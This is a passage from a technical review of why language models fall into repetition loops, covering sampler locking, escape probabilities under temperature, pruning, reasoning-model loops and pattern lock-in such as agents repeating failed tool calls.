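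The two mechanisms can combine so that a model gives the highest probability to a path that has already failed. Suppose there are ten paths. The training walks take the right one half of the time, split the other half equally among four wrong ones, and never take the remaining five. A model that has just returned from one of the four wrong paths may have learned to give that path its training probability of 0.125. If it can't distinguish the other nine, it divides the remaining 0.875 equally among them, giving each about 0.097, so the failed path is the most probable choice. In the experiment, this version produced much stronger loops than the one with five paths. The student's repeated error in the divisibility problem looks similar, but there the teacher gave the correction a far higher probability, so small random errors can't be the whole cause.

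### Going in circles before the wording repeats

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched the model's attention for the start of a loop. They built a test called LoopBench, with 700 problems that require long step-by-step work. Some involve calculating square roots or divisions to as many as 500 digits, and others involve logic puzzles, route planning or the Tower of Hanoi. They distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat for longer than any problem requires, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat.

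Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model. Long calculations often produce repeating digits legitimately, and according to the paper, these digits fill the recent context until the model can't stop producing them. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had them on 45 per cent of the problems, while no instruction-tuned model without long reasoning exceeded 3 per cent.

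In a statement loop, the reasoning starts to repeat before the wording does. Duan and colleagues averaged the network's internal values over each sentence and used the averages to sort the sentences into 200 groups. In their examples, the text began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied. Most sentences in these groups expressed self-doubt or made another attempt, and many began with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe". They call such words high-entropy tokens because the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain where they occur.

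One paper compared 50 looping texts with 50 others and measured how much attention went to words such as "Wait" and "But", leaving out the opening tokens and the latest 128. Both the number of these words and their share of attention peaked just before the verbatim repetition began. The paper concludes that the words draw attention away from the rest of the reasoning and so trigger the loop. The comparison can't establish that the words cause the loop, though, because a model that is stuck for some other reason would also write them more often.

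Duan and colleagues attribute a loop's persistence to V-shaped attention, in which most of the weight goes to the attention sinks at the start of the context and to the most recent tokens, with little in between. This pattern is usually harmless, but in a loop the recent tokens are all repetition, and they receive more attention as the loop continues. That increase could help explain self-reinforcement, although more attention doesn't always lead to more copying.

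The circling phase also gives some warning. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to score each sentence by how much its internal values resemble those in a loop, and kept a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here xᵢ is the score of sentence i, and r is the average score in normal text. A single suspicious sentence has little effect on the total, but a series of them raises it. The method raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops before they became verbatim, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead, but it also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of normal texts. The tests used similar numbers of looping and normal texts, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be if loops were rare. If only one text in 20 looped, about one alarm in eight would be genuine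 at the rates measured for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

### Where the two accounts differ

Both studies find that loops tend to start when the model gets stuck and rechecks or restates instead of moving on. They also find that repetition makes the model more confident, and that a higher temperature reduces loops without fixing the underlying problem. Numerical loops in Duan and colleagues' test persisted even at temperature 1.

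They disagree about the cause. Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and a model's size or whether it came from distillation, and blame the way models generate text rather than limited capacity. But separating their two kinds of loop removes much of the conflict over size:

| Model | Statement loops (%) | Numerical loops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9 | 17.1 |
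| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1 | 19.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3 | 26.4 |

Statement loops become less common as model size increases in both families, as Pipis and colleagues would expect. Numerical loops do not become less common, and in Qwen3 they become more common. An explanation based on the model missing the next idea in an argument applies less well to a calculation whose correct digits already repeat.

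The findings on distillation differ partly because the comparisons did. Pipis and colleagues compared students with their own teacher, while Duan and colleagues compared distilled models with models in general. One distilled model, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had statement loops on only 6.3 per cent of problems, fewer than Qwen3-8B, so distilled models don't always loop heavily. Duan and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.6 and a mild repetition penalty for the open models in these comparisons, whereas the highest loop rates in Pipis and colleagues' study come from greedy decoding with no repetition penalty.

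The main dispute is still over the role of words such as "Wait". Pipis and colleagues argue that a model returns to old material because it gives the step forward too little probability, and that the reflective words are a symptom of this. Research on pruned models gives this view some support.

### What pruning changes

Pruning removes parts of a model or sets many of its weights to zero so that it takes fewer resources to run. Lee and colleagues found that pruning raised their Llama model's failure rate under greedy decoding from 27 to about 63 per cent, even after further training to repair the damage. Under top-p sampling, the rate rose from 6 per cent to between 12 and 15 per cent.

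Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, measured entry and persistence separately in pruned reasoning models. They took chains of thought that the original model had finished correctly, cut them shortly after the right answer first appeared, and had each pruned version continue from there. They called a paragraph cyclic if its eight-word sequences overlapped heavily with those of an earlier paragraph. Entry is then the chance that a cyclic paragraph follows one with new content, and persistence the chance that it follows another cyclic one. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the percentages were:

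| Weights removed | Entry, 7B | Persistence, 7B | Entry, 14B | Persistence, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 28.3 | 3.3 | 20.3 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 32.7 | 5.9 | 27.1 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 30.7 | 8.1 | 32.4 |

Both models are versions of R1-Distill-Qwen. Removing half of the 7B model's weights raised its entry rate by about two thirds and its persistence almost tenfold.

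A Markov chain with two states, new and cyclic, shows why the rates of entry and persistence both matter. With the 7B model's rates before pruning, 2.6 per cent of paragraphs would be cyclic in the long run, compared with 10.9 per cent with its rates at 70 per cent pruning. Raising the entry rate alone would give 8.0 per cent, while raising persistence alone would give 3.6 per cent. Long runs depend on persistence, and the chance that a cyclic paragraph is followed by at least five more rises from about 1 in 49 million before pruning to about 1 in 370 at 70 per cent.

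Even so, the average run in this chain lasts less than one and a half paragraphs, so the figures can't fully describe a loop that continues to the token limit. The measure also misses loops inside a single paragraph.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked at paragraphs that began with a word such as "wait" or "hmm", and compared the probability of repeating the previous paragraph with that of continuing with new material. Over the first 32 tokens, the log-probability of repetition was on average 15.3 lower than that of new material in the original 7B model, but only 5.0 lower after 70 per cent pruning. The gap also narrowed at randomly chosen paragraph openings, so pruning made repetition relatively more likely in general, not just after the reflective words that Duan and colleagues describe as triggers.

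Many of these loops began after the model had reached the right answer. With 60 per cent of its weights removed, the 7B model often ran to the 16,384-token limit on a set of competition problems. The right answer appeared in 41 per cent of those unfinished texts, typically for the first time about 13 per cent of the way through. Quadrupling the token limit on AIME problems recovered very few correct answers.

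The pruned model could still identify where to stop. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it the original model's text up to the stopping point, it assigned a probability above 0.9 to the marker that ends the reasoning. In its own text, it kept returning to earlier steps and didn't reach such a point. After 70 per cent pruning, the marker's probability fell to about 0.04, so pruning had also weakened the model's ability to identify the stopping point.

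### Lists, tables and other structured output

The kind of text a user requests also affects whether a model starts to loop. Chen and Wang gave models 24 prompts for structured output, such as JSON records, tables, logs, lists and dialogue, and 12 prompts for ordinary prose. They sampled each prompt 15 times with a limit of 3,000 tokens, using each model's default sampler settings. They counted an output as looping if a span of at least four tokens occurred at least five times in a row and the repeats together covered at least 60 tokens.

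Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose texts and in 21 per cent of its structured ones. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7 per cent of its prose texts and 16 per cent of its structured ones. Three other models were given only the structured prompts. Gemma-2-9B looped in 1 per cent of its texts, Qwen3-8B in 25 per cent and Phi-4-mini in 34 per cent.

Records in structured text share many tokens, and even a few shared tokens at fixed positions reinforce one another. A correct list of records is therefore close to a loop, since only the contents of the fields change. Many of the prompts also asked for a specific number of different items. Producing a new item is harder than starting another record, so a model that fails to produce a new one may repeat an old one in the same format. Chen and Wang didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the star-shaped task, which also involves a choice between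 a hard step and an easy one.

### Larger and commercial models

Chen and Wang found loops in 15.6 per cent of Qwen3-4B's texts and 4.5 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's on another set of 20 prompts that mixed reasoning, lists and structured output. Qwen3.6-35B is newer as well as larger, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

Duan and colleagues also tested commercial models on LoopBench, using the providers' default settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3 per cent of problems with its reasoning mode on and 7.4 per cent with it off. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 4.7 and 6.7 per cent. Nearly all were numerical loops. Statement loops occurred on about two problems in 700 with reasoning on and on none with it off, and neither model looped on the AIME or on 200 graduate-level questions. Other commercial models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi, looped on 8 to 23 per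 cent of LoopBench problems.

When these tests were run, strong commercial models had almost stopped repeating whole sentences but could still get stuck in long calculations. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current frontier models.

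## When a loop can still be left

Unlike ordinary text, which can continue in many ways, a repetition loop continues only if the sampler picks each token of the loop unit in order. As long as it does, the wording of every future context is fixed, and so are the model's probabilities. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how likely a loop is to last.

Chen and Wang give the formula. Suppose that the loop unit has L tokens and that the sampler picks them with probabilities q₁ to q_L. The chance of completing one more copy is their product:

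Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

The escape probability for that copy is 1 − Q. The survival probability, which is the chance that the loop lasts for at least m more copies, is the product of the Qs for those copies:

P(m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

The formula works for any sampler that bases its choice on the text so far, including one that penalises repetition. Teacher forcing gives all the probabilities in one pass. The formula predicted a survival probability of 0.786, and actual sampling gave 0.789.

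Suppose a loop unit has ten tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.99 in every copy. Under plain sampling at temperature 1, the chance of completing one more copy is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, and the chance of completing 50 more is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. On average, the loop lasts for between nine and ten more copies. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, each loop token's probability exceeds the threshold by itself, so the sampler excludes every other token and the loop repeats indefinitely.

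If a model gives each next token of a ten-token loop a probability of 0.999, plain sampling has a 61 per cent chance of producing 50 more copies. At 0.9999, the chance is 95 per cent. Self-reinforcement raises these probabilities as the loop goes on, so a loop that is easy to leave after three copies may be very hard to leave after thirty.

The calculation treats the first different token as the end of the loop, although the text may return to the same loop a sentence later or enter a new one. In one GPT-2 sample at temperature 0.55, Farid observed two loops in succession, each lasting more than a hundred tokens before the text left it.

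### When the sampler removes every alternative

Let q be the model's own probability for the loop's next token and r its probability for the best alternative. Chen and Wang prove when a position locks, leaving the loop's token as the only choice, under four samplers:

- Plain sampling never locks a position, at any temperature above zero.
- Top-p, with a threshold above one half, locks it when q is at least the threshold.
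- Min-p locks it when r is less than the base value times q.
- Greedy decoding locks it when q is greater than r.

Top-p changes abruptly at its threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a position locks if q is 0.90, but if q is 0.89 the method also keeps the best alternative, however improbable.

Whether min-p lets the model leave a loop depends on how the probability outside the loop's token is divided. Suppose the loop's token has a probability of 0.85, the best alternative has 0.06, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.09. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the alternative. Min-p with a base value of 0.1 drops it because 0.06 is below the threshold of 0.085, so only the loop's token can be sampled. If the loop's token instead has 0.90 and a single alternative has nearly all the rest, top-p drops the alternative and min-p keeps it.

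A copy locks only if every position in it locks, so one open position is enough to let a loop end. Suppose nine of the ten tokens in the earlier example keep their probability of 0.99, and the tenth has the 0.85 just described. Top-p sampling at 0.9 then locks the nine, but at the tenth it can pick either the loop's token, with probability 0.85, or the alternative, with 0.06. The chance of staying in the loop is 0.85 / 0.91, or 93 per cent, for each copy, so the chance of 50 more copies falls from 100 per cent to about 3 per cent.

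Lee and colleagues express the same calculation as a general rule for top-p. Among the tokens that the sampler keeps, let a be the total probability of those that continue the loop and e the total of those that leave it, which they call the escape mass. The chance of staying is then

ρ = a / (a + e)

In the example, the 0.09 probability shared by thousands of tokens doesn't count towards e, because top-p discards all of them. Making a model less certain therefore helps it leave a loop only if the extra probability goes to alternatives that the sampler keeps. A loop is a lock when e is zero.

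Top-k sampling with k at two or more always keeps an alternative, so it can't force the loop's next token by itself. It can make top-p more likely to do so when top-p runs after it, as in llama.cpp's default order. For example, if the loop's token has a probability of 0.88 and the 20 most probable tokens total 0.97, top-k with k = 20 rescales the 0.88 to 0.907. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 then keeps only that token.

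Temperature has a similar effect if the software applies it before truncation, as the transformers library does. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models, also use this order by default. With top-p at 0.9, the loop's token needs odds of 9 to 1 to be the only token kept. If there is a single alternative, a temperature of 0.7 raises the original odds to the power of 1/0.7, so odds of about 4.65 to 1, or a probability of 0.823, are enough. If several alternatives share the rest, lowering the temperature shrinks their total even more, so a position may lock at an even lower probability.

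A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect. At 1.5, a position can lock only if the loop's token has an original probability of at least 0.964. If truncation comes before temperature, temperature doesn't affect which positions lock.

### How often loops lock

Chen and Wang applied these criteria to the eleven models whose self-reinforcement they had measured. For each model they used 150 loop units, including Wikipedia sentences, lines of dialogue, list items and pieces of code. They counted a unit as locked if every position was locked throughout the last ten copies they measured.

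Plain sampling locked none of the units. Top-p at 0.9 locked between 71 per cent (the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2) and 100 per cent of them, depending on the model, and min-p at 0.1 locked between 85 and 100 per cent. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before top-p raised the lowest figure from 71 to 89 per cent. It also made the final lock begin earlier in all eleven models. The median start ranged from copy 5 to copy 110 without the lower temperature, and from copy 3 to copy 38 with it.

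Ten locked copies don't prove that a lock is permanent. The probabilities would have to stay above the threshold forever, which no finite measurement can establish. Across all models, top-p locked at least one full copy of 1,612 of the 1,650 units, but only 1,568 were locked throughout the last ten copies. The other 44 either locked very late or opened again.

A loop also has to survive long enough to lock. Chen and Wang calculated the chance that a loop with three copies in the context would continue to the last measured copy under top-p. The table compares this chance, averaged over the units, with the share of locked units and with the loops that the same models produced when asked for lists, tables and other structured text:

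| Model | Units locked (%) | Survival from three copies (%) | Structured texts with a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99 | 70 | 25 |
| Phi-4-mini | 99 | 47 | 34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 37 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 11 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95 | 0.1 | 1 |

Nearly every unit eventually locks in all five models, so the share of locked units can't explain why Gemma looped so rarely. Survival from three copies is a better guide, because in Gemma a loop at that stage almost always ends before it can lock, while in Qwen3-8B it usually lasts long enough. The comparison is rough because it covers only five models, and the last column also depends on how often each model starts a loop.

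### How temperature changes the chance of leaving

Without truncation, the sampler can still leave the loop, but the chance may be so small that it hardly ever does. Chen and Wang found that the smallest chance of leaving at a single position ranged from about 3 in a million in one model to 2 in ten trillion in another. How quickly the chance of leaving grows with temperature depends on the logit gap, the difference between the logit of the loop's next token and that of the best alternative.

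Farid derives the relationship directly from the softmax formula. If an alternative trails the loop's token by a gap of Δ, it is exp(−Δ/T) times as probable, where T is the temperature. With several alternatives, S is the sum of these factors, and the chance of staying in the loop at that position is 1 / (1 + S). At low temperature, the smallest gap in the whole copy matters far more than the others, so the escape probability for the copy is approximately

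r ≈ m × exp(−Δ/T)

Δ is now the smallest gap, and m is the number of alternatives with that gap, usually one. Each halving of the temperature squares the escape probability. With Δ = 4 and m = 1, it is about 1 in 55 at temperature 1, 1 in 3,000 at 0.5 and 1 in 9 million at 0.25.

The same exponential appears in physics as the Arrhenius law, which describes how the rate of a chemical reaction depends on temperature. It also gives the average time a randomly jostled particle needs to escape from a hollow, or potential well, with the depth of the well in place of the gap. The particle has to drift up to the edge, whereas the sampler leaves in a single step. The gap also tends to widen with each copy in the context, while the depth of the well stays fixed.

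How the gap grows determines whether an endless generation would ever leave the loop. Farid proves results for three patterns of growth.

If the gap widens by a fixed amount with every copy, the loop has some chance of continuing forever at any temperature, though raising the temperature lowers that chance. Suppose there is one alternative per copy, the gap starts at 3 and grows by 0.5 each time, and the temperature is 1. The chance of leaving is just under 5 per cent in the first copy and shrinks by about two fifths with each further copy. These chances add up to less than 13 per cent, so the loop has at least an 87 per cent chance of never ending.

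Logarithmic growth is slower, and whether the loop is certain to end then depends on the temperature. If the gap in copy c is Δ₁ + γ ln c, the escape probability falls in proportion to 1/c^(γ/T), and the loop is certain to end if the temperature T is at least γ. For example, when γ is 1, the escape probability falls as 1/c at temperature 1, so the loop is certain to end. At temperature 0.5 it falls as 1/c², and the loop may go on forever.

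If the gap levels off, the escape probability approaches a fixed value above zero, so the loop is certain to end at any positive temperature, although this can take extremely long. With a single alternative and a gap that has levelled off at 4.2, the loop lasts about 67 copies on average at temperature 1, about 4,400 at 0.5 and about 20 million at 0.25.

### Escape from loops in GPT-2 and Pythia

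To find out which pattern real loops follow, Farid had the smallest GPT-2 and the 160-million-parameter Pythia model continue 40 short openings for 320 tokens each with greedy decoding. Both models ended in a loop for 37 of the 40 openings. The median loop unit was 23 tokens long in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia. Because the contexts in a loop are fixed, Farid could calculate the exact escape probability at every temperature from the logits of these runs.

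The gap grew quickly at first. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second copy to 2.33 in the sixth, and was 3.63 among the loops that reached a twentieth copy. In Pythia, it rose from 0.47 to 1.83 over the same span and reached 2.77 by the tenth copy. The gap widened from the second copy to the sixth in all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid compared and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops.

The exponential law fitted well at low temperature. Farid estimated the gap from how quickly the escape probability changed with temperature, then compared the estimate with the gap in the logits. They typically differed by 6 to 7 per cent. Since the law follows from the softmax formula, the agreement mainly shows that the low-temperature approximation works at the temperatures tested. Survival rates measured by sampling from the models also matched the calculated ones within the expected random error.

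A levelling-off curve described the growth of the gap better than a straight line or a logarithm for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops. The median plateau was 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia. One reason is that the network's internal state changes less as the loop repeats. In GPT-2, the final vectors of matching tokens in successive copies differed by about half their length at first, but by only about 1 per cent by the twelfth copy. The logits are a linear function of these vectors, so they also change less and less.

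Farid concludes that none of these loops would last forever under plain sampling, but the runs were too short to establish that. A 320-token text holds only about 14 copies of a 23-token unit, and a gap that seems to have levelled off by then could start rising slowly again. Most of Chen and Wang's curves were still rising slowly after 200 copies, though they follow the typical token rather than the weakest one. Fifteen of the 36 GPT-2 loops also fitted one of the other two patterns better.

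The theorem by Hu and colleagues supports the conclusion for models that meet its assumptions. The conclusion also holds for a system that drops the oldest tokens, because the gap can't grow further once copies fill the window.

### The temperature at which half the loops survive

If the gap has levelled off, the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of lasting for N more copies follows from the escape law. When escape is rare, the survival probability is about exp(−N × r). Setting this to one half gives N × m × exp(−Δ/T) = ln 2, and solving for the temperature gives

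T½ = Δ / ln(mN / ln 2)

For GPT-2, the best fit has Δ = 7.0 and ln m = 10.6. For 16 more copies, or about 370 tokens with the median loop unit, the denominator is 10.6 + ln(16 / 0.693) = 13.7 and the temperature is 0.51. For 1,024 more copies, or about 23,600 tokens, the denominator is 17.9 and the temperature is 0.39. Making the text 64 times longer lowers the temperature by less than a quarter because the denominator grows only with the logarithm of the length.

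The two fitted constants summarise the combined effect of many alternatives with different gaps, which all contribute to escape at temperatures around 0.5. Taken literally, the constants would mean a gap of 7.0, much wider than the measured 4.2, and 40,000 equally good alternatives (m = e^10.6). Using only the nearest alternative overestimates T½ by a median of 37 per cent. The figures for long texts assume that the gap has levelled off, because Farid extended each loop by repeating the escape probability of its last recorded copy.

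After the first few copies, the median chance of staying in a loop for the rest of the 320 tokens was 89 per cent at a temperature of about 0.3 in both models. It fell to 50 per cent at about 0.53 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Pythia, and at 0.75 it was 6 per cent in GPT-2 and 1.5 per cent in Pythia. When the models instead wrote 200 tokens from the original openings with plain sampling, 68 per cent of GPT-2's texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3. The share was 27 per cent at 0.5 and at most 6 per cent at 0.7, and no text looped at 0.9 or above.

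Raising the temperature to avoid loops soon makes the text incoherent. Farid scored the same texts for repetitiveness and for how improbable they were under a separate model, using human writing to set the limits. By these measures, GPT-2 did best at a temperature of 0.8, where 82 per cent of its texts were neither repetitive nor incoherent. Less than a quarter passed at either 0.6 or 0.9. At 0.6, most exact loops had gone, but much of the text was still repetitive in less regular ways.

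Farid also compared four Pythia models that had learned from the same data in the same order:

| Parameters | Level of the gap | T½ for 16 copies | T½ for 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 160 million | 3.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 410 million | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 1 billion | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Larger models were harder to get out of a loop, and greedy decoding led to loops about equally often at every size. But the two largest models wrote coherent text over a wider range of temperatures than the 160-million-parameter one, so their temperature could be raised further without making the text incoherent.

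The trend seems to conflict with the results for the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested, where the larger models seemed to leave a larger share of their loops. Those models ran at temperature zero, where the exponential law predicts no escape. A loop then ends only if another token becomes more probable than the one that continues it. This might happen more often in a large reasoning model, even if the gap in the loop's favor is wider the rest of the time. Pipis and colleagues also counted 30-token sequences that repeated anywhere in a response, even if the repeats did not form an unbroken loop.

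### Loops that outlast the text without a lock

Chen and Wang tested how much the locks themselves matter by removing truncation. They asked two models for 360 structured texts each, with a limit of 3,000 tokens, and counted the texts in which a loop continued to the limit:

| Sampler | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with truncation, temperature 0.6 | 59 | 54 |
| No truncation, temperature 0.6 | 53 | 40 |
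| No truncation, temperature 1 | 24 | 0 |

Loops in the second and third rows can't lock in, yet at temperature 0.6 most of them still reached the limit. Raising the temperature to 1 made a much larger difference, as the escape law suggests. Suppose a 20-token loop unit has one alternative per copy, with a gap of 6. Over the 150 copies that fit into 3,000 tokens, the chance of leaving is about 0.7 per cent at temperature 0.6 and 31 per cent at temperature 1. Ending the loops didn't always produce better answers. At temperature 1 without truncation, Llama produced 47 per cent of the different items the prompts requested, compared with 66 per cent under its default sampler.

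How well the word "absorbing" fits a loop depends on the sampler and the length of the text. With top-p, min-p or greedy decoding, a loop can be absorbing in the exact Markov-chain sense, as long as every token of the loop unit keeps meeting the lock criterion. With plain sampling it can't be, and if the gap levels off, the model is certain to leave every loop eventually. But within a token limit, a small enough escape probability has the same effect as a lock. A user who receives 3,000 tokens of repetition isn't helped if the loop would probably have ended by token 300,000.

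Much larger models also get stuck without a lock. Roush and colleagues disabled the end-of-text marker so that ten models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, would write 16,000-token stories. At temperature 1, between 95 and 100 per cent of the texts ended in heavy repetition under top-p, min-p and three newer truncation rules. The share was 56 per cent with top-k at 50 and 41 per cent with plain sampling, neither of which can lock a position. Samplers that admit unlikely tokens also make it harder for a loop to form, which may explain part of the difference.

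Roush and colleagues then tried to prevent locks by always keeping the two most probable tokens available for sampling. At temperature 1 this made almost no difference, because inside a loop the second token has a probability of about one in a million, a logit gap of 13.8. Over 16,000 tokens, the sampler would pick the second token an average of 0.016 times. Temperature 2 halves the gap, which raises the probability to about one in a thousand and the average to 16 picks.

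Roush and colleagues' experiment at temperature 2 agreed with this estimate. They used a sampler called top-nσ, which keeps only tokens with logits close to the highest. When the sampler always kept a second token, the share of texts ending in repetition fell from 75 to 2 per cent. The stories still scored only 3.3 out of 10 with an automated judge, about the same as before. Always keeping a second token also caused errors where only one token was right. In coding tasks at temperature 2, it raised malformed commands per attempt from 0.06 to 9.6.

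Forcing a model to write for so long exaggerates the problem. When nine of the models could stop and were asked to continue each time they did, their looping rate under top-p fell from 95 to 50 per cent. Six newer models, with up to 122 billion parameters, looped less in the forced test, at 56 to 81 per cent under the five stricter truncation rules.

These tests count loops in finished texts but don't measure the gap inside the loops. The exact escape probabilities come from small open models, with up to 9 billion parameters in Chen and Wang's study and up to 1 billion in Farid's. The gap was wider in larger Pythia models, so a temperature that gets GPT-2 out of a loop may be too low for a larger model.

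## Patterns that persist without word-for-word repetition

In pattern lock-in, a model keeps repeating a style, format, error or behaviour set early in the context, without copying the earlier text word for word. It may turn every answer into a list, make one arithmetic mistake after another, retry an action that has just failed, or steer every conversation to the same theme.

The chance of leaving a verbatim loop can be calculated exactly from the model's probabilities. This isn't possible for a looser pattern, because a vast number of different texts continue it and researchers have to decide which ones count. If they define the pattern broadly enough, it will look absorbing because almost any continuation counts as part of it.

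To show that a pattern comes close to an absorbing class, researchers need to measure both how likely the text is to stay in the pattern from one step to the next and how often it returns after being pushed out. A high chance of staying isn't enough, because the task may repeatedly require the same pattern. A model that receives fifty requests for recipes will write fifty lists of ingredients, regardless of its earlier answers.

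A stable pattern may also depend little on the early context. Training gives each model default tendencies, which may make it drift towards the same ending from almost any opening.

### Headings and lists

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, calls headings and lists quasi-absorbing because they narrow what can follow, lowering the entropy of the continuation. A first numbered item makes a second very likely, whereas a semicolon barely constrains the next sentence. A model that starts a structured format by chance should therefore tend to stay in it.

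The evidence comes from counting 24 stylistic features in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models and comparing their frequency with that in human writing. On average, the models used bullet points 31 times as often as people did, numbered lists 19 times as often and headings 169 times as often. They used semicolons at only 3 per cent of the human rate. One small model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, skews the average for headings because it used them about 2,100 times as often as people did. The other twelve models averaged about 8 times the human rate.

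How often a format appears can't show whether it persists. If half of all lines are list items, the model may be switching format every two lines or every hundred. Low entropy doesn't imply persistence either, since the words after "Yours sincerely" are highly predictable but the letter ends within a few words.

Mahapatra's other explanation, context shift, doesn't require a pattern to persist. Users mostly ask for explanations, and explanatory writing has more headings and lists than fiction. A better test of lock-in would be to give a model the same request after an answer in list form and after one in plain prose, then measure how long any difference in format lasts.

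It is also unclear how much of the style comes from instruction tuning. Mahapatra compared four models before and after tuning, found no statistically significant difference in any of them, and concluded that tuning doesn't make the distortion worse. But average overuse rose in three of the four, and in OLMo it went from 8 to 105 times the human rate. A few extreme features dominate these averages, so the test could easily miss a real change.

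### Errors that lead to more errors

The evidence for lock-in is better when the pattern is a tendency to make mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

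Some decline is inevitable, because small chances of error add up over many steps. But the models' accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. Earlier mistakes don't directly explain this drop, because Sinha and colleagues checked each new total against the model's own previous total, even when that total was wrong.

The decline could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so length was not a problem at that size. As the share of wrong totals increased, accuracy fell even in these models.

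Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Copying a particular string can't fully explain it, because each wrong answer is a different number. They compare it to learning from examples in the prompt, where the model continues the kind of text the context suggests. A history full of mistakes is evidence of an author who makes mistakes, much as a single unfriendly token reveals the Waluigi in Nardo's toy model.

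Self-conditioning doesn't have to be absorbing. Let e be the share of wrong answers in the history and f(e) the chance that the next answer is wrong. Over a long run, the share settles at a value where f(e) = e. Suppose, with invented figures, that

f(e) = 0.02 + 0.9e

A model with no previous mistakes then errs 2 per cent of the time, but its own mistakes make further ones more likely, and its error rate eventually settles at 20 per cent. The error state is absorbing only if f(1) = 1, meaning that a model whose previous answers were all wrong is certain to get the next one wrong.

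Models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode was about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the software removes earlier reasoning from the history, so the model works out each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

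Neither asking ordinary models to reason step by step nor asking them to check their answers removed the effect, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it. The same model therefore behaves differently depending on the early context, and training determines how much that context matters.

### Repeating an action that has just failed

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a calendar or a file system. When an action fails, the software usually adds the action and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the action. The measure is the corrective gain:

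G = log p(action before the record) − log p(action after the record)

G should be positive, but in a simulated office with twelve tools, it was negative for all six models tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable on average. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

The record of a failed call adds both the call's wording and the news of its failure to the context. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The wording alone accounted for 83 per cent of the increase. A second failure of the same call raised the log-probability of repeating it by 3.3, but a third added only 0.7 more, so this form of self-reinforcement also seems to level off.

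Gumaan made these failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out a required argument. Greedy decoding never chose them without the record, but chose them in 19 per cent of cases once the record was present. A real agent, by contrast, mostly fails with actions that it was already likely to choose.

The difference turned out to be crucial. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, repeated the measurement with eight small models in Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The table shows how often greedy decoding chose the failed move:

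| Probability of the move before it failed | Chosen before the record | Chosen after the record |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% |

The record made unlikely mistakes more likely and likely mistakes less likely. Afterwards, a move's probability depended very little on its earlier probability, with a difference of 1 in log-probability between two moves shrinking to about 0.18. But when most of the moves were unlikely ones, only four of the eight models clearly became more likely to repeat them, and Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to.

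The record of a failure may not be what causes an agent to repeat it. Two of the models also played whole games with greedy decoding, and 72 per cent of their failed moves repeated an earlier failed move. This rose to 94 per cent when the software deleted each failed attempt and prompted the model again. In the office simulation, deleting failed calls raised the share of repeats from 31 to 80 per cent. Deleting the record restores the exact context that preceded the failure, so greedy decoding makes the same choice again. Keeping the record helped the models stop repeating failed actions, though not reliably.

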